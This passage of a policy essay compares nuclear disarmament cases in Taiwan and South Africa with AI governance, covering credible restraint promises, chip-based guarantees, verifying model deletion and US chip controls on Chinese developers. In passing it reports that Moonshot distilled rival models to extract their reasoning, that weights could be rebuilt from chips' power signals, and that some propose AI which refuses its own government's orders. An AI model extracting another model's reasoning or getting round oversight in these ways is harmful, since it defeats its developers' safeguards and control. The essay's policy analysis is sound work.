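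In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and American officials confronted his successor, Lee Teng-hui. For years Taiwan had answered their questions with civilian cover stories that the Americans could not disprove, but Albright told Cheung that Chang's evidence was too strong to deny. Lee gave President Ronald Reagan written guarantees, and by March Taiwan had stopped building the plant and shut down the reactor, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported.

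The Americans also wanted the equipment gone. Fifty trucks filled the separation plant with concrete, using most of what the island produced that day. The United States took away the heavy water and, over several years, most of the reactor's used fuel.

### Why the last promise held

The United States had much the same leverage over Taiwan in the 1970s as in 1988. In both periods it sold Taiwan arms, helped protect it, supplied enriched uranium for its power stations, and could block imports that its industry needed. If anything, it had more to withdraw in 1976, when the defense treaty was still in force. A difference in leverage therefore can't explain why Taiwan kept its last promise but not the earlier ones.

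In 1976 the United States accepted Taiwan's promise about one activity, and in 1977 it accepted a broader promise that still allowed the reactor to restart. In 1988 it removed Taiwan's means of making plutonium, so a later government that changed its mind would have to start again with a new reactor. By then the United States also knew much more and could ask about particular rooms and documents.

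The change of president complicates this account. Albright and Stricker write that the Reagan administration acted when it did because it feared that General Hau would seize power after Chiang's death and order the weapons built. Lee was a reformer who needed American support, and Taiwan was becoming a democracy, which makes a weapons program harder to keep secret. If Chiang had lived another five years, he might have signed a fourth promise and tried to evade it too.

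Taiwan fits the definition of abandonment even though it stopped under pressure. It had the scientists, a working reactor and a partly built plant, and could have continued if it had been willing to lose its ally. It has not resumed the program in nearly four decades, even as China's military has grown much stronger. Estimates of how quickly it could resume range from a relatively short time (Thinking Taiwan) to several years (Albright and Stricker).

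Taiwan's case suggests that a protector can end a program if the state depends on it, if it can see inside the program, and if its protection replaces at least part of what the weapon would have provided. The United States also opposed the Indian and Pakistani programs but had no such leverage over either country. American protection fell far short of replacing a Taiwanese bomb, since the conflict with China remained unresolved and Taiwan's leaders did not fully trust the United States to save them. But they still received American weapons and training, which they would have lost by continuing the program. Doubts about American protection had made the bomb attractive, but if the United States had withdrawn entirely, it would have had nothing left to threaten Taiwan with.

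### Making a promise about AI believable

A government that fears a rival's AI has a similar reason to train its own frontier models, and would want some assurance before it stopped. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might provide that assurance. It imagines that the United States develops AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks well before any other country does, and so gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a rival that believed it was might attack first. To prevent such a war, the United States would have to convince its rivals that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest don't ask the rivals to give up AI in return, but a security guarantee offered in exchange for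 stopping AI development would need to include such a promise.

Anyone can make a promise, so diplomats and scholars look for costly signals, which are commitments that involve a sacrifice. Patell and Guest adapt a standard model of crisis bargaining to compare these signals. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and state B decides whether to attack immediately, which would harm both sides, or wait. If B waits, A gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

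Suppose an aggressive A would gain 100 by using its advantage, and each side would lose 40 in a war now. If A spends 30 on a gesture and can't get the money back, B learns nothing about whether A is aggressive, because an aggressive A would spend 30 to avoid losing 40 in a war and then go on to take its 100. Suppose instead that A accepts a penalty that it pays only if it breaks its word. A penalty of 60 is too small, because an aggressive A would pay it and still come out 40 ahead. If the penalty is 100 or more, an aggressive A gains nothing by breaking its promise, so B can wait even without knowing which type it faces.

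Patell and Guest see two obstacles to finding such a penalty. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a promise made today must bind a state that will be far stronger by the time it has to keep that promise. A country that dominates the world can ignore foreign anger, and a sum that seems enormous now may seem trivial once AI has multiplied its economy. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A sincere government may have an insincere successor, or the same leaders may change once they hold so much power. Taiwan experienced this in the 1970s, when a new generation of American officials came to value relations with Beijing more than the treaty their predecessors had signed with Taiwan in 1954.

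One speculative remedy is escrow, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that it would lose them if it broke its promise. But if its AI were powerful enough to overrun an adversary, the United States might also be able to take the chips back by force.

A foreclosure guarantee would go further and make the promise impossible to break. The United States would build only AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities, or that refused to use them against other countries even when ordered to. If rivals were sure of this, they would not need to worry about American intentions. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check every known model and establish that there were no secret ones. A model that never designed a weapon could still make a scientific discovery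 that led to one. And since AI systems help to build their successors, the guarantee would have to carry over to each new generation.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the more likely case, where rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would abuse it. Modest measures such as sustained diplomacy and stronger congressional control over the use of force might then be enough to keep a rival from starting a war. Persuading a state to abandon frontier AI would take much more. A government that decides against attacking American data centers can still train its own models, which is an easier way to protect itself than war. Patell and Guest also point out that American restraint might only need to last until the rival catches up. A state that had stopped developing AI would never catch up, so it would need a promise of restraint that lasted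 indefinitely.

### Guarantees built into chips

Some researchers hope that hardware could make such promises last. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses fitting AI chips with a secure processor that could prove what a chip had been used for, or block computations that break agreed rules. In one application, a "sovereignty guarantee", a state would continue to develop AI while assuring others that this would not threaten their sovereignty, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. It might promise not to develop technologies such as highly advanced missile defense, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. The chips would help verify this, for instance by showing that the AI in a military drone had been trained to refuse offensive missions.

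This would partly solve the problem of changing intentions. The chips could be set to accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states had cryptographically signed them, so a new government could not cancel the arrangement just by announcing it. To leave, it would have to make chips without the device, which would take time and give the others some warning. By contrast, the United States left its 1972 missile defense treaty with the Soviet Union in 2002 by giving six months' notice.

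Aarne and Petrie call these ideas radical and speculative. States could list the technologies already known to threaten nuclear deterrents, but inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system to catch those that AI has yet to invent. Even the simpler checks are difficult, because a chip can hardly detect whether it is being used to fly a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying packages or bombs.

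Aarne and Petrie's most serious objection is that a lagging state that accepted a sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead, and would then be too weak to renegotiate if an unforeseen weapon appeared. They therefore expect laggards to use their leverage early and ask for a guarantee that preserves the balance of power, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, a veto over new training runs or a duty to share the best models. Leading states would much rather promise to respect sovereignty. If Aarne and Petrie are right, China would want limits on American AI in exchange for any limits on its own, and an American promise of good behavior would not be enough.

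### Countries without frontier models

Countries without frontier developers may also be hard to reassure. The research organization Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and warns that middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could lose most of their economic and military weight. Their most immediate worry is losing access to American models. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Forethought cites, had already concluded from the handling of Anthropic's Mythos model that this access was under threat.

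In June 2026 the United States government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). The other G7 members would not get access either, according to a report relayed by Human Events in *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). When NATO met in Ankara in July, Washington was deciding which allies could use the models with the strongest hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. The suspension was brief, but Reiners (2026) notes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that it increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty. Taiwan's leaders reacted similarly to the sudden cut in military aid in 1970.

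Forethought recommends that middle powers bargain with what the United States needs from them, including chips and chipmaking machines, rather than build their own frontier models. It thinks they would find it very hard to catch up. They could host American data centers in return for guaranteed access, and threaten to supply China instead if the United States refused. The United Arab Emirates has made a broadly similar bargain, accepting conditions in exchange for American chips.

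In the long run, Forethought wants superintelligent AI that refuses to help the United States crush other countries. It admits this would bind the United States only if Americans permanently gave up the power to retrain or replace the AI, a step they might well consider insane.

A simpler answer to these fears is that American allies have lived with this kind of dependence for decades. Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear weapons instead of building their own, and companies in all three countries use American AI. An American guarantee need not be perfect, since Taiwan's was not. An ally that loses access to American AI for a few weeks can also use open models, which no foreign government can switch off once someone has downloaded them.

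This is a good argument that a country can be reasonably secure without frontier AI. It is weaker evidence for abandonment, because most of these countries never had a frontier program to give up. South Korea is trying to start one, and since 2025 its government has funded national teams to build models that could rival the leading American ones. The allies also depend on AI in a different way than they depend on a nuclear guarantee, which can work for decades without being used. A company that relies on an American model notices immediately when access ends. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that American models can now be suspended with little notice. The United States can therefore put pressure on its allies faster by cutting off models than it ever could by withholding reactor fuel, but each time it does so, it gives them another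 reason to want models of their own.

The guarantee best suited to this fear would be access the United States could not take back. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which the developer places a leading model on another state's secured chips. That state could use the model privately and permanently, but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The United States would keep some influence because the state would still need a new model whenever the old one fell behind.

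### Who could protect China or the United States?

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have no protector. China does not rely on the United States for its defense, and American officials cannot walk into a Chinese data center as they walked into INER. The United States has some economic leverage, since it could offer to lift its restrictions on chips. But it could not offer China protection in place of AI, because China would want protection from the United States itself. It could only promise not to use its own AI against China, and Patell and Guest think such a promise would be hard to make credible.

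A Chinese promise would be worth even less to the United States now. Because Chinese models are some months behind, American leaders can rely on their own lead, and they would need China's promise only after giving up that lead. A group of middle powers or an international agency could inspect both countries and perhaps hold chips in escrow, but it could not defend either country against the other.

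The United States and the Soviet Union were in the same position during the Cold War. Each could protect its allies, and some of those allies gave up nuclear programs, but nobody could offer the superpowers a similar bargain, and neither gave up its own weapons. They could, however, offer each other limits that both could verify. A draft treaty to halt the race to superintelligence takes this approach to AI and would have both countries stop together.

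## South Africa: a government that dismantled its own finished weapons

South Africa could not count on outside help if attacked either, because apartheid, its system of white minority rule, had isolated it and brought an arms embargo. It secretly built six nuclear devices, then secretly dismantled them. Sweden and Taiwan stopped before they had a weapon, so South Africa is the test of whether a government can prove it no longer has weapons it made. An AI developer that promised to delete a trained model would similarly have to prove that it no longer had the model.

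### Six devices and part of a seventh

The devices used the simplest design, that of the Hiroshima bomb, in which a propellant charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a gun barrel into another to make enough for a nuclear explosion. According to ISIS, the institute whose work on Taiwan appears above, each device weighed about a ton, held roughly 55 kilograms of the uranium and would have yielded 10 to 18 kilotons. The country's atomic energy agency built the first in 1979 for an underground demonstration. The state arms company, Armscor, then built five that a modified bomber could carry. Because the first was built for a demonstration, Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, counts only these five as weapons. Armscor had also made the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh device.

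The program was small. Armscor's bomb plant employed about 100 people in the early 1980s and 300 by 1989, only half of whom worked directly on weapons. Stumpf (1995), who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, put the program's total cost at under 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the time.

Officials say they never meant to use the bombs. They say the plan, if an invasion threatened, was to tell the United States or another power about them privately. If nobody intervened, South Africa would then announce the bombs or set one off underground. Roger Jardine, the science policy coordinator of the African National Congress (ANC), the main anti-apartheid movement, did not believe this. Many in the ANC thought the government would have dropped the bombs on black Africans to preserve white rule.

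F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by Barletta and Ellington (1999), reports that in the same month he told his senior advisers that the country had to end both apartheid and the nuclear program to escape its isolation. The cabinet approved a dismantling plan in November. The enrichment plant closed on February 1, 1990, and de Klerk issued his written order on February 26.

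Technicians began dismantling the first device in July. De Klerk chose to have the devices dismantled one at a time, which kept a working deterrent almost to the end. Destroying half of every device first would have disarmed the country sooner. Armscor melted down the uranium and sent it back to the Atomic Energy Corporation at night. South Africa joined the NPT on July 10, 1991. The last uranium went back in early September, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect.

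The treaty did not oblige South Africa to reveal a program that it had already ended, and the government said nothing for another year and a half. Stumpf told ISIS that the government feared hostile inspections like those under way in Iraq. By late 1992, the ANC was alleging that the government might have hidden weapons-grade uranium. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on March 24, 1993, and opened the sites to the IAEA. A CIA brief from the next day, *South Africa* (1993), interpreted the speech as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad. That September, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that everything its team had found was consistent with the program South Africa had declared.

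### Why de Klerk gave up the bomb

De Klerk gave parliament two main reasons for dismantling the bombs (De Klerk, 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). The first was that the threat had gone. Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its 50,000 troops from Angola, where South Africa had been fighting, and the Cold War was ending. The second was that the bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations.

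The vanished threat can't fully explain the decision. Armscor went on finishing bombs and building new weapons laboratories for most of a year after the Cuban agreement, until South Africa had a new president. De Klerk also spoke to his advisers two months before the Berlin Wall fell. The bombs had never mattered much to the war, either. Kelley points out that Armscor completed no devices for about five years in the mid-1980s while its engineers corrected a safety defect, even though the fighting in Angola was going badly. A government that thought its survival depended on the bomb would presumably have hurried. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) maintains that de Klerk had never accepted the military case for the bomb, although the foundation has reason to stress his foresight.

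Isolation fits the timing better. Stumpf explains that joining the NPT looked worthless under apartheid because other countries would have kept shunning South Africa anyway. Once de Klerk intended to end apartheid, the country stood to gain from giving up the bomb, and the United States did lift its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined the treaty. Stumpf also argues that when the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor in the mid-1970s, it lost what little leverage it had and pushed the country toward the bomb. That argument depends on when the weapons program began. Stumpf says it began in 1977, after the cutoff, but de Klerk and the IAEA say 1974, before it. If the program began in 1974, the cutoff may have hardened South Africa's resolve but did not create the program.

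De Klerk's government may also have wanted to keep the bomb from the black-led government that free elections would bring, though this third motive is disputed and de Klerk did not mention it. The timing is suggestive, since he signed the order fifteen days after releasing Nelson Mandela from prison. The foundation's essay says only that he did not want to enter negotiations encumbered by nuclear weapons, which could mean several things. Kelley links the 1993 invitation to inspectors to the approaching end of apartheid, because the outgoing government wanted a clear record, but does not offer this as the reason for dismantling the weapons. The motive is harder to reconcile with the fact that de Klerk's government left its successor hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Officials destroyed the last policy papers at about the time of the speech,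 so historians may never settle the matter.

If the transfer of power was the deciding factor, the case offers little guidance for AI, because few governments or companies with frontier models expect to hand them to an opponent. But the decision has outlasted the government that made it. Mandela's cabinet adopted a policy against the spread of weapons of mass destruction within months of taking office, and South Africa has not resumed the program.

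### Accounting for the uranium

By the time inspectors arrived, South Africa had dismantled the bombs and destroyed most of the documents. The inspectors could still check its account because highly enriched uranium is scarce and heavy, and producing it leaves traces.

Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible. South Africa's pilot plant needed more than a decade to produce about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to at least 80 percent. The declared devices' seven cores, at 55 kilograms each, used 385 kilograms of it, leaving too little for an eighth. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* reports an estimate by the weapons expert Gary Milhollin that 250 kilograms were missing, but he had assumed 25 kilograms per bomb rather than 55.

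Armscor had weighed its uranium to the nearest tenth of a gram every time it left or entered the vault. The inspectors audited the transfers between Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation and concluded that Armscor had returned all the uranium it received. The audit could not rule out that the enrichment plant had made more enriched uranium than anyone admitted, so the inspectors also calculated a balance for the plant. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant has to equal the total in the product, the depleted waste and losses.

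At first the figures did not match. The waste filled more than 270 cylinders and held far more uranium-235 in total than the product did, but nobody had measured it carefully because it was worth so little. If it held three times as much, a 5 percent error in measuring the waste would equal 15 percent of the product, or about 60 kilograms, enough for a bomb. The inspectors spent 21 months comparing thousands of operating records with the declared output, until the discrepancy was small enough to be explained by normal uncertainty.

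They also compared the serial numbers on surviving bomb parts with Armscor's logbooks and watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert with sand and concrete. They counted a bomb part as destroyed if nobody could recognize its function or recover its critical dimensions, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than making a new one.

The verification left some gaps. South Africa had kept no record of dismantling the demonstration device, or of how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into its experimental models. It had also barred inspectors in advance from asking about foreign suppliers or about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs, limits that Kelley (2023) considers reasonable in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Kelley was the only IAEA employee with the clearance to examine the designs, so that part of the finding rests largely on one person's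 judgment. The agency later lost most of its files on the visits, and some that turned up in 2008 were shredded. It did not formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010.

In 2004 de Klerk said that South Africa had accounted for "every milligramme," according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA nuclear technology was destroyed, says De Klerk* (2004). The IAEA more cautiously found it reasonable to conclude that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. South African History Online notes that some independent researchers still question the production total and the extent of foreign help. Any error in the balance was limited, though, because the plant might have made enough extra uranium for one more bomb but not for fifty.

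### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

No such balance exists for a trained AI model. A kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, so inspectors who find it in a vault know it is not in a bomb. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, leaves the original unchanged and uses up no scarce material. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

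Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of more advanced AI, calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Developers routinely make many copies of a model's weights during training, because they load the weights onto many chips at once and repeatedly save the model's state in case a run fails or they want to return to an earlier version. An inspector might require a tamper-proof log of every copy. But someone could still reconstruct the weights from physical signals the chips give off, such as their power use, and a developer with the hardware in its own building would find this easier than any spy would. If the developer had already published the weights, deleting its own copies would achieve nothing.

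South Africa could not offer perfect proof either, and the IAEA accepted its account partly because its officials opened every site the inspectors asked to see and answered their questions. An AI developer could do much the same by destroying its storage drives in front of witnesses, handing over its access records and letting inspectors interview its staff. That might well satisfy a government that already trusted the developer, but it would probably not be enough between the United States and China, because a small oversight would matter more. One percent of South Africa's uranium was four kilograms, too little for a bomb of that design, whereas one overlooked copy of a model is the whole model, and its owner can make a thousand more. A model with one surviving copy would therefore not meet the IAEA's definition of destruction.

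Whoever hid a copy would still need chips to run it, but according to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. To keep anyone from using a hidden model, inspectors would have to find or monitor even very small clusters in every country that might have a copy.

### Giving up the next model instead

South Africa destroyed its finished bombs, closed the plant that made their uranium, and abandoned its work on more advanced designs. Closing the plant and abandoning the designs correspond to an AI developer promising not to train stronger models, which it could do while keeping the ones it has. Destroying the bombs, the unusual part of South Africa's case, corresponds to deleting existing models, which is the part nobody can verify for AI.

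Closing the enrichment plant is the better precedent, because a large training run also needs a facility that inspectors can find. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Inspectors could count these data centers and the chips inside them, as an agreement to monitor chips would require. However, they would have to monitor several companies, while the IAEA had only one pilot plant to monitor.

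A developer that keeps its old models falls behind only while others keep training. If every developer stopped training, the old models would remain the best in the world, and a hidden copy would keep its value. Barnett also warns that a model able to do AI research could help its owner find cheaper ways to train a successor. A promise to stop training is therefore worth most if developers make it before such a model exists.

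Verification alone does not make disarmament irreversible. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Forden, 2022) adds that something must prevent the country from starting again. South Africa dismantled its enrichment plant under IAEA supervision and in 1993 made it a crime for its citizens to help develop nuclear weapons. It kept its uranium, under safeguards, to make medical isotopes. A developer that gave up training could likewise keep its data centers to run its existing models. In both cases, the means to start again stay in the country, and inspectors have to keep monitoring them.

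Uranium is easier to monitor over the long term than AI chips because the amount needed for a bomb changes slowly. With a more advanced design, South Africa's seven cores would have been enough for about fourteen bombs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years, and at the fastest, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters unless governments also restricted the research that reduces the number of chips needed, and Barnett concedes that such restrictions would be hard to enforce.

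## Chinese developers under American chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese developers need, but it has not asked China to give up frontier AI as it asked Taiwan to give up reprocessing. This makes China the main test of whether withholding what a project needs can end it when its developers want to continue. Four years after the controls began, Chinese companies are still training large models and are a few months behind the American leaders, though several expect their next models to be late.

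### Four years of chip rules

The Commerce Department issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It required a license to sell China any chip that exceeded both of two limits, one on calculation speed and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Large training runs need fast calculation and fast data exchange because thousands of chips work on the same model at once. The rule stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training. It also restricted the machines that Chinese factories would need to make comparable chips.

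Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The Commerce Department had restricted both chips in October 2023, when it replaced its limit on data exchange with one based on calculating performance. It also extended the rule to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's calculating speed but plenty of fast memory, so it ran models well but was poorly suited to training them.

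In December 2024 the department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need for their own AI chips. A month later the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of some models. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

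President Trump also changed course on direct sales. His administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed it that summer in return for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is better than either chip the United States banned in 2022. American companies had moved on to a newer generation, so the United States could loosen the limit and still keep the best chips China could import behind those American companies used.

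### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

These rules did little about chips that stayed outside China. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data center and train a model there without importing any. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that rented chips were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

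*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a data center takes on such customers after it has bought the chips. Officials will decide each application on its merits. The bureau also added a license requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them, but exempted American companies operating there.

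Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a license, so the rule had barely begun to work by early December. Customers and suppliers seem to have been adjusting in advance. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting one of Nvidia's newest chips, the B300, fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November.

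The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. KIberblick equates this to about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 operations. A cluster at the limit could finish that in a little over five months. Epoch AI's much rougher estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released four months earlier, is 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take the same cluster more than fifty years. Without a license, a Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power to train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking, but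 far too little for the largest American training runs.

The bureau anticipated that a developer might rent just under the limit in several places, so it counted the chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources and balance their workloads as one system. Training a single model across several sites would probably link them in this sense. A developer could still free its chips in China for training by using separate sites for separate tasks, such as running finished models for customers at one and testing small experimental models at another.

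The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The American uranium contracts with Sweden also allowed one use and prohibited another. But a recommender system and a language model can run on the same chips, so the exemption depends on data center operators knowing what their customers are doing.

### Chips already in China

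China's domestic computing power comes from three roughly equal sources, according to a researcher's Bloomberg interview summarized in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). These are Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips, and foreign chips that companies bought under license or before a rule covered them, such as DeepSeek's H800s. The estimate for smuggled chips is the least certain.

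Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, and prices for restricted chips inside China have since risen. Better enforcement could explain this, but EconoTimes notes that smugglers may also have become better at hiding shipments. The higher prices are some evidence against better hiding, since undetected chips would still add to the supply, but rising demand could also have pushed prices up.

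The same researcher estimated the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 70 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent. These shares exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is why the November rule could matter so much.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long each Chinese model took to match an earlier American score. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, scored 145 in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 that April, so the lag was about seven months. The average lag since 2023 is also about seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every model that set a new high on the index during that time was American.

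More recent figures are lower, though most of them compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair substitute, but it leaves out Chinese companies' closed models. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. A study by Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

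Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than the overall figures suggest. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent on an American and British test, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the overall gap at only about 3 percent that month, but percentages depend on the benchmark's scale. On the index that Raschka used, the December gap was 8 percent.

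These measures cover only public models. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the real lag is longer, but nobody outside those companies knows by how much.

The lag seems to have shrunk while the controls were in force, but this doesn't show that the controls failed. Chinese developers might have caught up completely if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted. Still, access to chips is evidently not enough to reach the frontier. Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells, yet Raschka found that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, almost twice as far as Moonshot's model.

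### Late models in the fall of 2026

Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times, carrying a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, says the company then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year but might need until early 2027 or later. On November 23 it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, as a stopgap. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. That would delay its next major model, Kimi K4, to around the middle of 2027.

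Tencent also said in November that its next model would be late. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. EconoTimes quotes Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, who attributes both the delay and the slower growth to the chip controls. This is plausible, but the companies' own plans and finances may have contributed too.

The reports about Z.AI and Moonshot make it easier to separate the causes because they also mention distillation, in which a new model is trained on a stronger model's answers. These answers are most useful when they include the stronger model's reasoning, because the new model can then learn how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude. Distillation saves a developer much of the work of finding out which examples and practice tasks improve a model. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*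 (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. One of Reuters' sources blamed their safeguards for part of the delay to GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had also slowed its work. The November rule cannot be the main reason GLM-5.5 missed a November date, because the rule took effect on the 19th and gave existing suppliers three months to comply. Blocked distillation therefore seems to account for more of the delay up to the end of the year than chips do, though chips would account for more of any further delay into 2027. This evidence comes from a few anonymous sources, some of whom may want to blame the Americans for ordinary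 engineering problems.

A shortage of chips and a block on distillation also make each other worse. Distillation lets a developer get more out of limited computing power, so a company that can no longer distill needs more chips. A company with plenty of chips can generate its own training material and needs distillation less. The American government can restrict chips by rule, but each AI company has to protect its own models from distillation. Moonshot responded to the safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic by distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

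If Moonshot did release models half as often, its lag would grow even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. If every major release came out two months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and releases were six months apart, the lag would grow from two months to eight before the next release and average five. With releases a year apart, it would grow to 14 months and average eight. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller than this if Moonshot issued intermediate versions or other Chinese developers released models in between, and larger if the chip shortage also made each new model weaker.

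### A simple calculation of the delay

A rough model shows how long a shortage of chips could hold a developer back. Assume that a model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A developer has 1/R of the leader's computing power. Each year its own computing power grows by a factor c, and better methods make every chip more productive by a factor a. It reaches the leader's present level after t years, when (c × a)^t = R. Taking logarithms gives

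t = ln R / ln(c × a).

If a developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power (R = 10), and each year its computing power doubles (c = 2) and methods become three times as efficient (a = 3), t is ln 10 / ln 6, or 1.3 years. If the controls stop its computing power from growing (c = 1), t is 2.1 years.

But the leader also keeps advancing. If the leader's computing power grows fourfold every year and the other developer's only doubles, the ratio between them, R, doubles every year and rises from 10 to 80 after three years. The other developer then needs ln 80 / ln 6, or about 2.4 years, to reach the level the leader had at the three-year mark.

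The result depends heavily on a, and the estimates of it in Barnett range from 3 to 60. The low end is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months. Higher estimates are possible partly because that measure excludes improvements to the later stages of training. The table gives t in years for both ends of the range and for a value in between.

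| Situation | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10, own computing power doubles yearly | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| R = 10, own computing power does not grow | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| R = 80, own computing power doubles yearly | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

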